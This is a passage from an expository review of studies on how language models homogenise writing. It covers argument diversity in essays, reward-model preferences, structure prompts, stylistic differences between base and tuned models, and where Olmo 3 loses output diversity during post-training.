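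Kim and colleagues present this as a partial recovery of human diversity, but they don't report how well a second group of people would do. They found that 65.3% of human arguments have no match among up to four other human writers, which suggests that a second group of about that size would cover only about 35%. A model that covers half of the human arguments in about five essays does better. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts individual arguments and the other counts groups of matching arguments. Broad claims also match more easily than narrow ones, which helps the models. But missing half of what five or six people wrote is not in itself evidence of a narrow range.

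The small number of writers also affects the opposite comparison. Between 40% and 52% of the models' diverse arguments in the *New York Times* debates matched nothing the human writers said. One of these was that restaurants should remove salt shakers from tables to reduce sodium consumption. Many people hold that view, but none of the six writers in that debate argued for it.

### Reasons that fit many topics

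Kim and colleagues compared how essays supported a shared conclusion. They took 16 *New York Times* debates in which all five models and at least three people had made the same main argument, and calculated the unique rate for the supporting arguments.

| Source of the supporting arguments | Unique rate | Unique rate if only equivalent arguments match |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
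| Models, question only | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Models, diverse set | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model, positions of different people | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Different models, position of one person | 6.8% | 56.4% |

Under the stricter test in the third column, most of the models' reasons are also unique, so the models are often making overlapping points rather than identical ones. The rows are in the same order under both tests, and the gap between people and models is similar, at 32 and 34 percentage points. A similar comparison in *Boston Review* under the looser test gave 42.2% for people and 16.3% for models.

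The fourth row shows that assigning an identity did little to vary the reasons models gave for their arguments, even though each model received a different person's biography, tone and main argument for each essay.

The human writers usually gave more specific reasons than the models did. A model made this comparison without being told which group had written which set of arguments. One human writer argued from Hurricane Sandy, and another wanted companies to prevent data breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patches. One model wrote about "externalities" when discussing data breaches, and another cited unnamed research in a debate on where sex offenders may live. General reasons like these fit many essays, which may be why models repeat them.

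Some arguments even fit both sides of a debate. Kim and colleagues also took 26 yes-or-no debates and compared essays that strongly supported the proposition with essays that strongly opposed it. Models used 12.7% of their supporting arguments on both sides, compared with 6.5% for people. On child labour, for instance, one model essay supported applying Western standards everywhere and another opposed it, but both warned that bans push children into more dangerous informal work. However, models also repeated themselves more than people did when arguing for the same side (60% to 66%, compared with 35% to 41%), so most of the difference across sides may come from their general repetitiveness.

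### From thesis to support to proposal

Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the role of every paragraph. The main roles were thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession and proposal, and a paragraph could have more than one. They then counted how often one role followed another. The first four rows of this table give the percentage of paragraphs with the first role that were followed directly by a paragraph with the second. The last row gives occurrences per 100 sequences of three paragraphs.

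| Sequence | NYT, people | NYT, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then more support | 50.5 | 36.0 | 54.5 | 29.7 |
| Support, then proposal | 12.3 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| Concession, then proposal | 14.6 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Rebuttal, then more rebuttal | 21.2 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Thesis, support, proposal | 1.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

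The models were more likely than people to open with a thesis, give some support and end with a proposal. In both publications, they followed a paragraph of support with a proposal more than twice as often as people did. People were more likely to add more support.

This is only a tendency. In the short essays, models used the exact sequence of thesis, support and proposal more than three times as often as people, but it made up only about 6% of the models' three-paragraph sequences. In the longer essays it was rare for both groups. Models left a rebuttal sooner than people did in the short *New York Times* debates, but stayed with it longer in the longer *Boston Review* essays.

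The labels are rough. On a sample of 83 paragraphs, the roles Gemini assigned exactly matched the researchers' final labels only 51.3% of the time, and two researchers working separately agreed with each other 54.2% of the time. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between people and models, so they are unlikely to have produced a gap this large. Paragraph length is a more serious problem. A writer who spreads one body of evidence over three short paragraphs, as newspaper writers often do, adds two steps from support to support without changing the argument.

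A second set of labels recorded whether each paragraph was argument, explanation, narration or description. These labels were more reliable, agreeing with the researchers' own in 91.5% of cases. In the *New York Times* debates, 71.5% of human paragraphs were labelled as argument. For models, the figure was 89.7% when they were asked for a diverse set of essays and 89.1% when they were assigned a position. Although the request for diversity explicitly covered the order and style of the argument, it changed what the models argued much more than how they argued it.

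All five chatbots are tuned models, so these results don't show which stage of training produced the habits. Kim and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour safe, broadly acceptable answers, and they tested part of this idea on automatic evaluators.

### Which essays automatic evaluators prefer

If reward models give common arguments higher scores, preference training could make those arguments even more common. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators: two general-purpose reward models (Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM), two procedures in which a language model compares answers (MT-Bench and WildBench), an evaluator that grades essays on 15 aspects of argument quality, and a reward model for creative writing.

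In the first comparison, each evaluator judged essays that shared a main argument with another essay in the same group against essays whose main argument was unique. In the second, it judged a human essay against a model's essay with an equivalent main argument. The table gives the percentage of debates in which the evaluator favoured the shared argument in the first comparison and the model's essay in the second.

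| Evaluator | Common argument, model essays | Common argument, human essays | Model's full essay | Model's main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.3 | 74.7 | 100.0 | 84.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.3 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| MT-Bench | 69.4 | 64.3 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| WildBench | 64.0 | 70.3 | 89.5 | – |
| Argument quality | 63.7 | 62.0 | 96.2 | 62.7 |
| Creative writing | 61.8 | 59.3* | 50.7* | 55.0* |

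\* Not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

All six favoured common arguments, and all but the creative-writing model clearly favoured the chatbots' essays. The preference for common arguments is more ambiguous, because an evaluator with no bias towards the familiar could produce the same result. Kim and colleagues point out that a rarer argument isn't necessarily better, and that many people may make an argument because it is sound or answers the question directly.

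The quality of the claim is less likely to explain the results for full essays, because the two main arguments were equivalent. The scores might instead reflect the reasons, the structure or the prose. The reward models may also have scored each essay as a chatbot's reply to the question, and a newspaper column that opens with an anecdote would be an unusual reply. The six evaluators are not fully independent, because MT-Bench, WildBench and the argument-quality test all used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

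Nobody in this experiment trained a chatbot on the scores or asked human raters to compare the essays. The results show that some reward models would push training in the observed direction, but not that such models caused the five chatbots' habits. Human raters may similarly favour text that feels familiar, which is known as typicality bias.

### Prompts that describe a structure

A user who wants a less predictable structure might try explaining to the model how such texts work. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) tested this on the introductions of research articles. They used the linguist John Swales's well-known CARS ("Create a Research Space") description, which divides an introduction into three moves, with ten smaller steps in all. The author establishes a territory (why the topic matters and what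 others have found), then establishes a niche (what is missing), and then occupies the niche with the new study.

Four models wrote introductions for 76 published linguistics articles, using each article's content and information on the works its introduction cited. Each model wrote two introductions per article, 608 in all. One came from a basic prompt, and the other came from a prompt that defined the moves and steps and allowed moves to recur and appear in any order.

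The human introductions used 5.3 of the ten steps on average, and 28% left out an entire move. The models used 6.1 to 7.4 steps and nearly always included all three moves. If an author had not mentioned a gap in earlier research, for instance, the models usually added one.

The models used fewer different sequences of moves when they were given the definitions. ChatGPT's total fell from 18 with the basic prompt to 9, Claude's from 24 to 11, Gemma's from 14 to 8 and Qwen's from 35 to 25. The 76 human introductions contained 36 different sequences, so by this measure Qwen's introductions with the basic prompt were almost as varied as the human ones. Not all models, then, use a narrow range of sequences.

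Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the models followed the order in which the prompt listed the moves. The prompt also told them to plan the moves before writing, so they could have used the definitions as a checklist. Listing the moves in random order would help separate these explanations. Knowing the scheme doesn't seem to affect people the same way. Four of the 76 articles the researchers examined were by authors who discuss move analysis in their own work. None of the four followed the standard order, but the sample is very small.

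The difference is large enough for an informed reader to usually tell Claude's introductions from people's. A student who had studied the scheme and a summary of the models' habits correctly classified 90% of a set of 120 introductions, half by people and half by Claude. The student identified all 30 that Claude wrote with the definitions and 24 of the 30 it wrote without them. Readers who don't know what to look for might do much worse.

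Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite effect in student essays. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, they had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 school essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College. One prompt asked only for an improved essay. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and clearer links between paragraphs. GPT-5 then rated every essay on several five-point scales. The simple prompt reduced the variance in ratings for depth of argument by 47%, while the detailed prompt increased it by 89%.

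But the two studies measure different things. A depth score counts how many layers of reasoning connect a claim to its evidence, and essays can differ in depth while having their parts in the same order. An instruction to add counterarguments and rebuttals to 1,375 essays probably makes their outlines more alike, which the depth score would not reflect. With the detailed prompt, the variance in how well the essays held together also fell by 68%, nearly as much as with the simple one.

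### Essays that people write with a model

Revision shows how a model changes a text that already has a structure. When the prompt simply asked for improvement, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on the five-point cohesion scale, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between strong and weak writers almost disappeared because the weak essays improved so much, which few teachers would object to in itself. Part of the narrowing may also come from the rater, GPT-5, if it gives about a 4 to most fluent text.

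Inoshita and colleagues define originality of structure as distance from standard ways of organising an essay. After the model's revisions, the score for the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, so the model did remove unusual structures. But the average for all the students' essays rose from 1.51 to 1.74, because most of them were already very formulaic. A model can therefore seem conventional compared with *New York Times* contributors but slightly unconventional compared with school pupils. The range of viewpoints within essays also varied more after revision.

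The students took no part in these revisions, whereas a writer using a model could reject its changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of these 55 generated little or none of their text with it, and the others relied on it heavily.

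The heavy users' essays cited experts and statistics more often than essays by people who wrote without a model, and drew less on personal experience. The share of their essays that stayed neutral on the question was 68.9% higher. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

Participants were given access to the model at random, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money, or no story to tell, may have been more willing to let the model write. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, where three models revised drafts of 86 university students' essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised the same drafts themselves. The models reduced the proportion of pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students' revisions usually changed the proportion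 of any part of speech by less than 5%. This suggests that the models themselves make prose less personal, though pronouns are only an indirect sign of the kind of argument an essay makes.

### Where people learn these forms

Teachers have long given people similar plans. The University of North Carolina Writing Center's guide *College Writing* describes the five-paragraph essay of American high schools. The essay's first paragraph ends with a three-point thesis, the next three paragraphs discuss one point each, and the last sums up. Sawchuk (2016) reports in *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?* that critics call the form rigid and constraining, but that many teachers still use it to some degree.

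Handouts on opinion columns give a different order. One from Harvard Kennedy School starts with a hook, followed by a diagnosis of the problem, a prescription, a concession and a call to action. Bazelon's *Outline for an Op-Ed* (2010), for a Yale Law School workshop, includes a caveat paragraph that often begins with "to be sure". The OpEd Project's *Op-ed Writing* recommends a statement of the argument followed by three sets of two pieces of evidence and a conclusion, but says this structure "is not a rule". Courses on academic writing use Swales's moves in a similar way, and Sadallah and colleagues mention software that identifies the moves to give novice writers feedback.

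The models' typical essay resembles a mixture of these plans. It opens with a thesis, as a school essay does, and then moves from problem to solution, as the Harvard handout advises. But the handout suggests four or five paragraphs of diagnosis before the solution, and models often present the solution sooner. The published human columns are closer to the handout in this respect.

Models may have learned the plans from school essays and writing guides. Filters that select educational web pages may well keep such material, and the CARS experiment shows that describing a structure in the prompt can change how a model writes. But the web also contains millions of columns and blog posts that follow similar plans without mentioning them, so the resemblance alone isn't enough to identify the source.

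No published study seems to have traced a whole-argument template to a model's training data. The closest is probably *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which examines how OLMo 2 reasons about moral questions. It uses OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for phrases that also occur in the model's answers. Most of the matches came from pretraining data, especially web pages. But a search for exact wording can't find texts that share only a template. To find those, researchers would have to label the role of each paragraph in a large sample of training text, as Shaib and colleagues did with parts of speech, and current models label paragraph roles much less reliably than parts of speech.

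## The same opening continued by people, base models and tuned models

The essay comparison used only tuned models. To find out whether a base model already has the default voice, researchers have to compare a tuned model with the base model its developer started from. They can't just ask both models a question, because a base model may continue "Should cities ban cars?" with more exam questions instead of answering.

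In a better test, researchers cut a human-written text in two, give each model the first part, and compare its continuation with the original. The opening sets the topic and genre, so after 500 words of a podcast transcript, an accurate predictor should continue in the style of a podcast. If a tuned model drifts into another style and its base model doesn't, the cause must be post-training or the different prompts the two models need. In most of these comparisons, the tuned models do drift further, although the prompts explain part of the gap.

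### Grammar after a 500-word opening

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues ran this test on 12,000 English texts in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), which PNAS published in February 2025. The texts were academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. Each model got about 500 words of a text and had to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. If any model refused or wrote too little, the researchers dropped that text for all of them. This left 8,290 texts, which are probably tamer than the original collection.

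The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber used to describe how kinds of speech and writing differ. The table gives GPT-4o's rate for five of them as a multiple of the human rate.

| Feature | Meaning | Example | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | An "-ing" clause that adds a second action | "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" | 5.3 |
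| "That" clause as subject | A whole clause in the place of the subject | "That the shop closed surprised nobody" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | A noun formed from a verb or adjective | "destruction", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | Two words of the same kind joined by "and" | "clear and simple" | 1.9 |
| Agentless passive | A passive that leaves out who acted | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

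The tuned models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. The base Llama models were much closer to the human rates for both. The larger model in each pair showed much the same pattern as the smaller one.

Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. Base models also overused some words, but this looks accidental. The smaller base Llama used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated it 308 times.

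The base models still didn't write exactly like people. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human texts from one model's texts using only the 66 features. A simple classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, was right about 75% of the time for the base Llama models, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex classifier, which also takes combinations of features into account, did better on the base models. On the tuned models the two did about equally well, with the complex one typically reaching 93% to 98%. Base models therefore seem to use single features at nearly human rates but combine them somewhat differently.

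An early version of the paper attributed the tuned style to human preferences. The published version attributes it only to "the instruction-tuning process", because the developers haven't documented that process well enough to support a more specific explanation. The comparison of base and tuned models covers only two sizes of one model family. Johndrow reports in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, an article from the researchers' university, that the researchers want more models tested before judging how much instruction tuning matters.

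### How much human texts drift

A person's style also changes between the first and second parts of a text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, allowed for this when they repeated the test with 16 models and a collection of contemporary British English. They used six broad dimensions that Biber derived from features that tend to occur together. One runs from involved writing, which is close to conversation, to dense informational writing. For each dimension, a model's score is

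$$b=\frac{\text{average of (human second part}-\text{model's second part)}}{\text{standard error of (human second part}-\text{human first part)}}.$$

A score further from zero means the model's text differs more from the human continuation. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the scores can rank models but don't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to people overall. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. One dimension measures how far a text spells out what it refers to instead of relying on the situation. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did especially well on it, while nearly all the others failed. Most models also shifted from involved towards informational writing.

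One opening came from a memoir about the word "hope". The base Llama model continued it in the same confiding tone: "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." GPT-4.5 wrote of hope, "It's not apologetic; instead, it is brave, grounding, life-giving."

Two results complicate the comparison. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which ended up with nearly identical scores, so part of its average gap comes from failures that have little to do with style. The prompt's wording also changed the style considerably. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with a short request to continue the text and once with the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used at the time. With the ChatGPT instructions, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short request.

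Milička and colleagues regard davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model than recent ones, whose training text may include chatbots' writing. If recent base models have picked up some of the chatbot manner from that text, comparing them with their tuned versions will underestimate the total effect of post-training on style. The researchers also tried the test in Czech but found no base model that could write usable Czech.

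### Overlap with human text and automatic detection

Counts of grammatical features depend on which features researchers choose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* instead looks up the models' wording in about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023. The study used eight pairs of base and tuned models and 100 openings in each of five genres, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

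For each word $i$ in a text of $N$ words, let $\ell_i$ be the length of the longest run of words that starts there and also appears somewhere in the collection. The overlap is the average,

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i.$$

If the collection contains "on the other" but never "other moon", the text "on the other moon" has runs of 3, 2, 1 and 1 words, and an overlap of 1.75. The last three columns below give the share of words in matching runs of ten words or more.

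| Genre | Overlap, people | Overlap, base | Overlap, tuned | Long runs, people | Long runs, base | Long runs, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
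| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |

The overlap falls from people to base models to tuned models in every genre. The human figures are too high to be a fair standard, because the collection includes many of the sources the human texts came from, and any text already in the collection matches in full. The gap between base and tuned models is more informative, and ranges from 31% for news to 6% for opinion pieces, the genre closest to the essays in the previous section. Some of this gap may come from memorisation, since a base model trained on a news story could reproduce parts of it.

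Models known for stock phrases can share less wording with human text because some phrases that chatbots use often are rare among people, as "tapestry" is. The sentence patterns in OLMo's summaries were common in its training text as sequences of parts of speech, but a tuned model can fill a common pattern with words that people seldom put together.

The study also ran the continuations through seven AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate in the study's own tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts as AI-written. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The only detector that didn't show this gap also wrongly flagged many human texts.

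A low detector score may just mean that a text doesn't sound like a chatbot, since commercial detectors are presumably trained mainly on chatbot output. The figures therefore don't show that 90% of base-model texts would pass for human with a careful reader. The researchers also selected the base texts, filtering out degenerate ones and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 help choose among the rest. Nor does a style closer to human prose make a text better written. Even after this selection, when Claude compared 50 sets of continuations for fluency, it preferred the tuned model's text to the base model's about 94% of the time.

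The openings were also less closely matched than in Reinhart and colleagues' test. Base models got 75 to 100 tokens of the human text, usually after a short label such as "The following is an opinion piece." Tuned models got a chat request to write about the topic and begin with roughly the first 50 tokens of the human text. As a check, the researchers gave three tuned models the same raw text as their base versions. The tuned models' detection rates were still higher than the base versions', by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama and Qwen, a good deal of the original gap seems to depend on the prompt. But the check may understate the gap, because the raw prompt substantially lowered the quality of the tuned models' writing, and broken text may sound less like a chatbot.

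*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* also finds that in many models, part of the style lies along a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### News paragraphs by older and newer models

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models a much shorter opening, consisting of the headline of a *New York Times* article and the first three words of its opening paragraph. Base models from 2023 (the first LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) continued articles from late 2023 and early 2024, and newer tuned models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral and GPT-4o) continued articles from 2025. A computer grammar of English, written by linguists, then labelled every construction in the results.

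They measured variety with two indices from ecology, treating constructions as an ecologist would treat species. The Simpson index is one minus the coincidence measure $C$ that Skobelev and colleagues used. The Shannon index depends more on rare constructions. If $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$, it equals

$$H'=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

People used the widest range of constructions in both periods, and the newer models used the narrowest. For types of word, such as verbs that take a particular kind of object, the older base models were the most varied, ahead even of people, and the newer models were again the least. The human articles hardly changed between the two periods, so a change in news writing can't explain the difference. Sentence length shows it most plainly:

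| Writer | Average sentence, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| People, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

Short sentences almost disappeared from the tuned models' paragraphs. These models also favoured participial phrases such as "killing all on board", a pattern Reinhart and colleagues also found.

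The two groups of models differ in age, size and training data as well as tuning, and many of the newer ones are much larger. The two versions of Mistral are the closest to a fair comparison, because both have 7 billion parameters. The older base version wrote 38% short sentences and the newer tuned version 4%, so size alone can't explain the difference. But the tuned models were also told to write as a professional journalist and produce a paragraph of several sentences, for example two or three, which may have encouraged them to pack more into each sentence.

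Gude and colleagues suggest another cause, related more to accuracy than to taste. A model given only a headline has no information about who said what. The base models made up names and quotations, as a text predictor would, while the newer ones tended to avoid specific names, dates and figures. GPT-4o used very few quotations. If post-training discourages models from inventing details, it will also remove some of the grammar that news writers use to report facts, such as "critics said" followed by a clause. A fairer test would supply the facts along with the headline.

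### The claim that post-training adds nothing

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that post-training does not cause the "AI voice". The study counts 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". It divides each feature's rate in a model's output by its rate in a large sample of training text, then averages the ratios. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The study then compares four base models with tuned versions.

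| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if post-training had no effect. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the divergence worse. But a high p-value may only mean that the test is too weak to detect an effect. Three of the four averages more than doubled. OLMo's rose almost thirteenfold and still gave a p-value of 0.26, so this test could miss a very large effect. With only four pairs, if rises and falls were equally likely, all four would rise by chance one time in sixteen.

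One extreme ratio can also outweigh all the others in an average. Headings account for more than 80% of the tuned OLMo's average. The only fall in the table depends on a single phrase, "delve into", which the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 178 times as often as the baseline text. Without that phrase, the fall of 14% becomes a rise of at least 40%. Excluding a phrase after seeing the results isn't a fairer test, but it shows that the fall is weak evidence.

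An average near 1 doesn't guarantee human-like writing. A model that never used half of the features and used the other half twice as often as people would score exactly 1. One small model that Mahapatra trained with an added penalty was much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 787 compared with 48 without the penalty. Yet it scored 0.78, closer to 1 than any of the commercial chatbots. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned model is version 0.2.

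The baseline is also a problem because it sampled the whole training collection, which contains every kind of document, while all 15 prompts asked for exposition, such as an analysis of remote work. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20% of explanatory articles have headings, that 0.5% of other texts do, and that 2% of the collection is explanatory. Headings then appear in 0.89% of all texts, so a person who wrote only ordinary explanatory articles would have a ratio of about 22. Both members of a pair share this baseline, so it doesn't by itself favour either one, but it makes the ratios unreliable measures of how far models depart from people.

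Some chatbot habits also appear in base models when they write essays. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten topics. The base model produced 28 headings, lists and other formatting marks, while the tuned model produced 5. The base model also used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, while the tuned model used none in about 9,200. The sample is small, but it suggests that post-training can suppress a feature as well as amplify it.

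Mahapatra's explanation for the high ratios is sounder than the claim about post-training. People mostly ask chatbots to explain or analyse something, and such requests elicit expository prose, which has more headings, lists and phrases like "in conclusion" than text in general. In the mixture of document types described earlier, the request changes the weight of each type before the model starts writing. A user who only asks for explanations may therefore mistake the conventions of expository prose for the model's default voice.

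A matched opening removes most of this effect, but the tuned models in Reinhart and colleagues' test still wrote dense, noun-heavy prose after the start of a television script, possibly because post-training itself changes the weights. If most of the example answers in post-training explain or advise, a tuned model may keep returning to exposition even when the text before it is a story or a conversation. Mahapatra's shift of context would then be one of the ways post-training produces the default voice.

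## Where Olmo 3 loses variety during training

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot treats post-training as a single step. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, instead compared intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to find out when the model's answers to the same prompt start to resemble each other.

The researchers tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

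### Three lines from one base model

After the base model, Olmo 3's training splits into three lines:

- Think reasons at length before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples with reasoning from two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- Instruct answers directly. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through the same two later stages, with about 260,000 preference pairs.
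- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, which differ in the tasks they earned rewards for and in the length of training.

By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, about 72% of Think's fine-tuning examples are mathematics, science or code. Many of the mathematics questions appear 16 times with different solutions. QwQ-32B wrote all 16, so Think could only learn the range of solutions that QwQ-32B tends to produce.

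### Measuring the variety of sixteen answers

The main measure is semantic diversity. A small neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of answers $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. With $K$ answers, the average distance over all pairs is

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-s_{ij}).$$

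It is 0 when all the embeddings are the same and close to 1 when the answers have almost nothing in common.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, between 1 and 16. Eight copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one would score 2. But 16 different stories would score only about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8. A low score can therefore mean a few repeated stories or many loosely similar ones.

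Two further measures cover wording and logic. Lexical diversity counts the different words and short word sequences in the 16 answers, with a correction for length. Logical diversity compares sentences at the same position in two answers. The score is near 0 if the sentences imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other.

### The loss at each stage

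The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In absolute terms, the average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct.

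Instruct started from Think after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, so its row is easy to misread. By then, 62% of the base model's diversity had already gone. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Over the full sequence, diversity fell 62 points, rose 24, then fell 23 and another 5.

Karouzos and colleagues say Instruct lost more variety than Think during preference training because Think had little left to lose. But the two models' preference data also differed, which may have contributed. Instruct's pairs included longer conversations and comparisons that a GPT model had judged.

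The RL-Zero models learned less than Think, so their 93% diversity figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In Instruct, the same kind of training removed 37 points of diversity on GSM8K alone.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Among correct answers to GSM8K, the average distance was 0.135 for the base model and 0.050 for Think, so most of the narrowing remains when mistakes are excluded. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers. Varied attempts can also be useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points.

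These results come from one model size and one sampling setting. At its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1.0, the base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the chosen setting slightly understates its usual variety. The researchers didn't test the tuned versions at other temperatures. Model size may also matter. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models told more varied stories, while larger tuned models generally told less varied ones.

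### Training data or training method

Think and Instruct go through the same three kinds of training but lose variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters as well as the method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, and two teacher models supply a narrower range of examples than many sources do. Instruct's 24-point gain in diversity fits this explanation, because it came from the same method with different data.

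It is still weaker evidence than an experiment in which only the number of teachers varies. Instruct's data also left out the reasoning and added examples of using software tools, and retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects. Karouzos and colleagues write that fine-tuning reduced diversity more for Think than for Instruct on all 15 tasks, but their detailed results show Instruct with less diversity than Think at that stage on two of them, IFEval and WildBench.

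Springer and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the role of data. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on equally sized sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories, which covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics also wrote stories about fewer topics. This shows that narrow data can narrow a model's output, although the experiment varied the topics of the stories rather than the number of writers.

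But broader data didn't make the final Olmo model more varied. On PRISM, which asks about contested values, Think and Instruct both kept 22% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls more than how much remains at the end.

Another possible cause is Think's long reasoning, which might lead all 16 attempts to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without reasoning. Diversity changed little on 12 of the tasks, and they conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But diversity roughly doubled on all three summary tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, almost the base model's 0.353. They nevertheless state that removing the reasoning never restores diversity. The added variety may come largely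 from bad summaries, since quality fell sharply, but the results on these tasks still don't support so general a claim.

### Better stories with less variety

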